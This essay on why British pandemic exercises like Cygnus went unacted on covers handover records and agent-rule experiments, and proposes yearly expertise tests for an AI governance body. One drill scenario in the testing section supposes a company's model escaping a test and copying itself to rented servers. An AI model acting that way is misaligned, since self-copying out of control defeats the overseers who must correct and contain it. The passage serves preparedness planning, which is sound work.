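In October 2016 Britain held a three-day exercise called Cygnus to test its plans for an influenza pandemic. More than 950 people took part, including officials from 13 government departments. They held four mock meetings of the government's crisis committee, set in the seventh week of a pandemic that would cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The exercise found that Britain's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. It produced 22 detailed lessons, including that hospitals and social care lacked extra capacity.

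According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, a committee of ministers discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017, but nobody mentioned the exercise's main conclusion. The committee created a board to improve readiness, then never met again. The board was supposed to finish its work in early 2018, but did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials prepared for leaving the European Union without a deal. By June 2020, months into the Covid-19 pandemic, 14 of the 22 lessons had still not been fully implemented.

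Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that he had been reassured that the board existed. Such reassurance is a common danger with follow-up bodies, because a minister can check that a board exists far more easily than he can check whether it has done anything.

The Inquiry blamed the lack of action on competing priorities, bureaucracy and weak institutional memory, and suggested that secrecy may have contributed. Some former ministers defended the Brexit preparations, saying that about 15,000 extra recruits had later been available for the pandemic and that officials understood supply chains better. But the Inquiry noted that the board was already behind schedule and would have missed its deadline anyway.

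Cygnus itself also had faults. It covered only influenza and left out how to stop the virus spreading in the first place. Only eight of 42 local resilience forums, which coordinate emergency services and councils, took part. An earlier exercise that year, Alice, covered MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. It produced 12 actions, including a briefing on South Korea's response and a study of quarantine, but the health department never assigned them to anyone. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not hear of Alice until 2022. Its former chief executive said that knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed local planning.

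The Inquiry concluded that exercises had become "an end in themselves", and that Britain would have been far better prepared if it had acted on them. It recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, a published report within three months of any emergency exercise, and, within six months, an action plan naming who will take each step.

Britain has since held a much larger exercise, Pegasus, based on a new virus from a fictional island. Its three main days were in September and October 2025, according to a ministerial statement republished by Parallel Parliament (2025). A minister said in the *Exercise Pegasus 2025 Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2026) that about 6,000 professionals took part in each phase. In the same debate, Lord Scriven reported that the local forums understood their roles better but lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained.

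The government used early findings from the exercise in its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, but planned to publish the full report only in winter 2026. That is more than a year after the main exercise days, though the government had also planned a final phase on recovery for summer 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to a public dashboard that tracks progress on the Inquiry's recommendations, which is a sign of better follow-up. But a wider review, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026), found the country underprepared and its resilience plans largely out of date.

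### What written records can save

During Cygnus, officials relied on their memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of consulting the plans. People remember a crisis they lived through more readily than a document they have never used, so an institution needs records that its staff will use.

Handover notes are best for recording the current state of the work, such as which questions a company has not answered and whom to call when it stops replying. They go out of date within months, and departing staff usually write them in their last week, when they are busiest. Archives can preserve the reasons for a decision for decades if someone wrote them down and a later reader thinks to look for them.

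Recorded interviews can capture more of an expert's judgement because the interviewer can ask why she distrusted one reading and accepted another. American weapons laboratories filmed retired designers for this purpose. But a recording can't show beginners the mistakes in their own work. Experts also can't pass on what they never knew, such as the impurity that made the warhead material Fogbank work.

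Hospitals have some of the best measurements of handovers. After nine North American hospitals introduced I-PASS, a structured method for handing patients over between shifts, medical errors fell by 23%. The hospitals also trained their doctors and observed them at work, so the notes alone did not produce the whole improvement. A doctor taking over a ward for the night also needs much less information than an official taking over a treaty file from someone who has left permanently. Nobody seems to have measured how much a handover note or an archive improves a public body's performance years later.

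An experiment with AI systems gives a clearer comparison, although it involved no people. In *RELIC*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had teams of AI agents write software together and propose rules when something went wrong. A rule might require a review before anyone changed shared code, for example. The researchers then gave a fixed set of these rules to new agents that had no memory of the earlier work and were starting new projects.

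| What the new agents inherited | Score for correct software behaviour |
|---|---|
| No rules | 25.4% |
| Rules as text | 34.6% |
| The same text, with rules also built into the workflow | 41.2% |

Written rules alone gave more than half of the improvement. The rest came from software that assigned the required tasks and checked that the agents had done them. People might gain less than the agents did from written rules, since busy officials do not read everything they receive, and more from built-in checks. The study of car-parts suppliers is consistent with this, because their improvements in quality checks lasted while their improvements to the production process faded. An AI testing body could apply this by having its software block the release of a result until a second person has rerun part of the test.

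### AI systems that search an institution's records

An AI system with access to an agency's files could help staff find records they can't locate or don't think to look for. A new official working on quarantine could ask what earlier exercises had found and receive the report on Exercise Alice within seconds. The system could also compare a draft plan with old action lists and point out that the same fault had appeared three times. It might interview departing staff about decisions the files don't explain.

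The system could not recover knowledge that nobody recorded, and finding the Alice report would not have made anyone carry out its actions. It might also present withdrawn guidance as current, or give a confident answer that the files do not support. Experienced staff would often notice these errors, but the newcomers who need the system most would not, much as inexperienced weapons designers may miss the errors in a simulation. Staff who let the system do all their searching and drafting could also get out of practice.

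No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured whether such a system helps a public body retain expertise. The experiment by Du and colleagues comes closest, but it tested AI agents using a short list of rules rather than officials using a messy archive. An agency could run its own trial cheaply by giving two groups of new staff the same ten questions from past cases, letting only one group use the system, and asking a veteran to mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. It should do this before the veterans leave, because afterwards nobody will be able to mark the answers reliably.

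### A yearly test for an AI body

An AI governance body could check its expertise once a year with four tests covering its response to an emergency, its records, its dependence on particular people and its ability to resume something it has stopped doing.

In an **unannounced incident exercise**, outsiders write a scenario, such as a company's model escaping from a test and copying itself to rented servers. They start it on an ordinary working day without warning, and tell the head of the incident team to stay out of it. They time how long the rest of the team takes to establish the facts, reach the right person at the company and brief someone with the power to act. The company has to agree in advance to take part at some point in the year, but the staff who answer the phone should not know the date.

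An institution can test its records and skills by repeating an old evaluation. Two people who joined in the past year receive the files from an evaluation that is at least a year old and try to reproduce its results without the original team's help. If they fail but the original team can still do it, the records are poor; if neither can, the institution has lost the ability. Because a company may withdraw an old model, each evaluation should include at least one model that the institution can download and keep. The newcomers should also say whether they would still use the test, since a result can be reproducible but no longer useful.

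**A count of tasks that only one person can do.** Managers list the body's essential tasks and write down who has carried out each one in the past year. Job descriptions are not good enough, because they show who is supposed to be able to do it. Suppose the body has ten essential tasks, different people know each one, and every member of staff has a 20% chance of leaving during the year:

| People who can do each task | Chance of losing a given task | Chance of losing at least one of the ten |
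|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 89% |
| Two | 4% | 34% |
| Three | 0.8% | 8% |

Training a second person for each task therefore helps a great deal. Colleagues sometimes leave together, especially after a reorganisation, so the real chances of losing all two or three people trained for a task are higher than these figures.

The body measures how long it takes to restore a lapsed procedure. It picks something it has not done for at least a year, such as securing a company's records or setting up an isolated computer for a dangerous model, and counts the working days until staff first do it correctly. This is more useful than asking staff whether they still could. NNSA, for example, was wrongly confident that it could still make Fogbank.

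The pass marks below are illustrative. No study has established the right ones, and each body should set its own according to how quickly it would have to act in a real emergency.

| Test | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|
| Unannounced incident exercise | Someone with authority has a correct briefing within four hours, and the team has reached the company |
| Repeat of an old evaluation | New staff reproduce 90% of the results, within the original margin of error, in two weeks |
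| Tasks only one person can do | None in emergency work, and no more than one in ten elsewhere |
| Restoring a lapsed procedure | First correct run within five working days, and no slower than the year before |
| Faults found the previous year | At least 80% corrected, with a named person and a date for each of the others |

The last row is there because of Cygnus. Britain had completed only 8 of the exercise's 22 lessons more than three and a half years later, so it would have failed by a wide margin. The Inquiry's deadlines of three months for a report and six for an action plan are a reasonable outer limit. An AI body whose tests can go out of date within two years has good reason to halve those deadlines. If the body must keep some findings secret, it should still send them to a legislative committee that can ask about progress.

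Outsiders should grade the tests, since managers who fear for their budgets may prefer easy ones. The scenarios also need to change each year, or staff will prepare for the test instead of a real emergency. One bad result may be bad luck, but an institution that takes longer every year to restore old procedures is probably losing expertise, even if it still passes the tests.

For a body of about 50 people, the yearly tests might take 100 working days in total, or about half of one full-time job. That allows 40 days for the incident exercise, 20 for the repeated evaluation, 5 for the count, 15 for the lapsed procedure and 20 for the outsiders. The incident team would also need shorter drills every few months, because people can lose half their accuracy on a hands-on procedure in under seven months.
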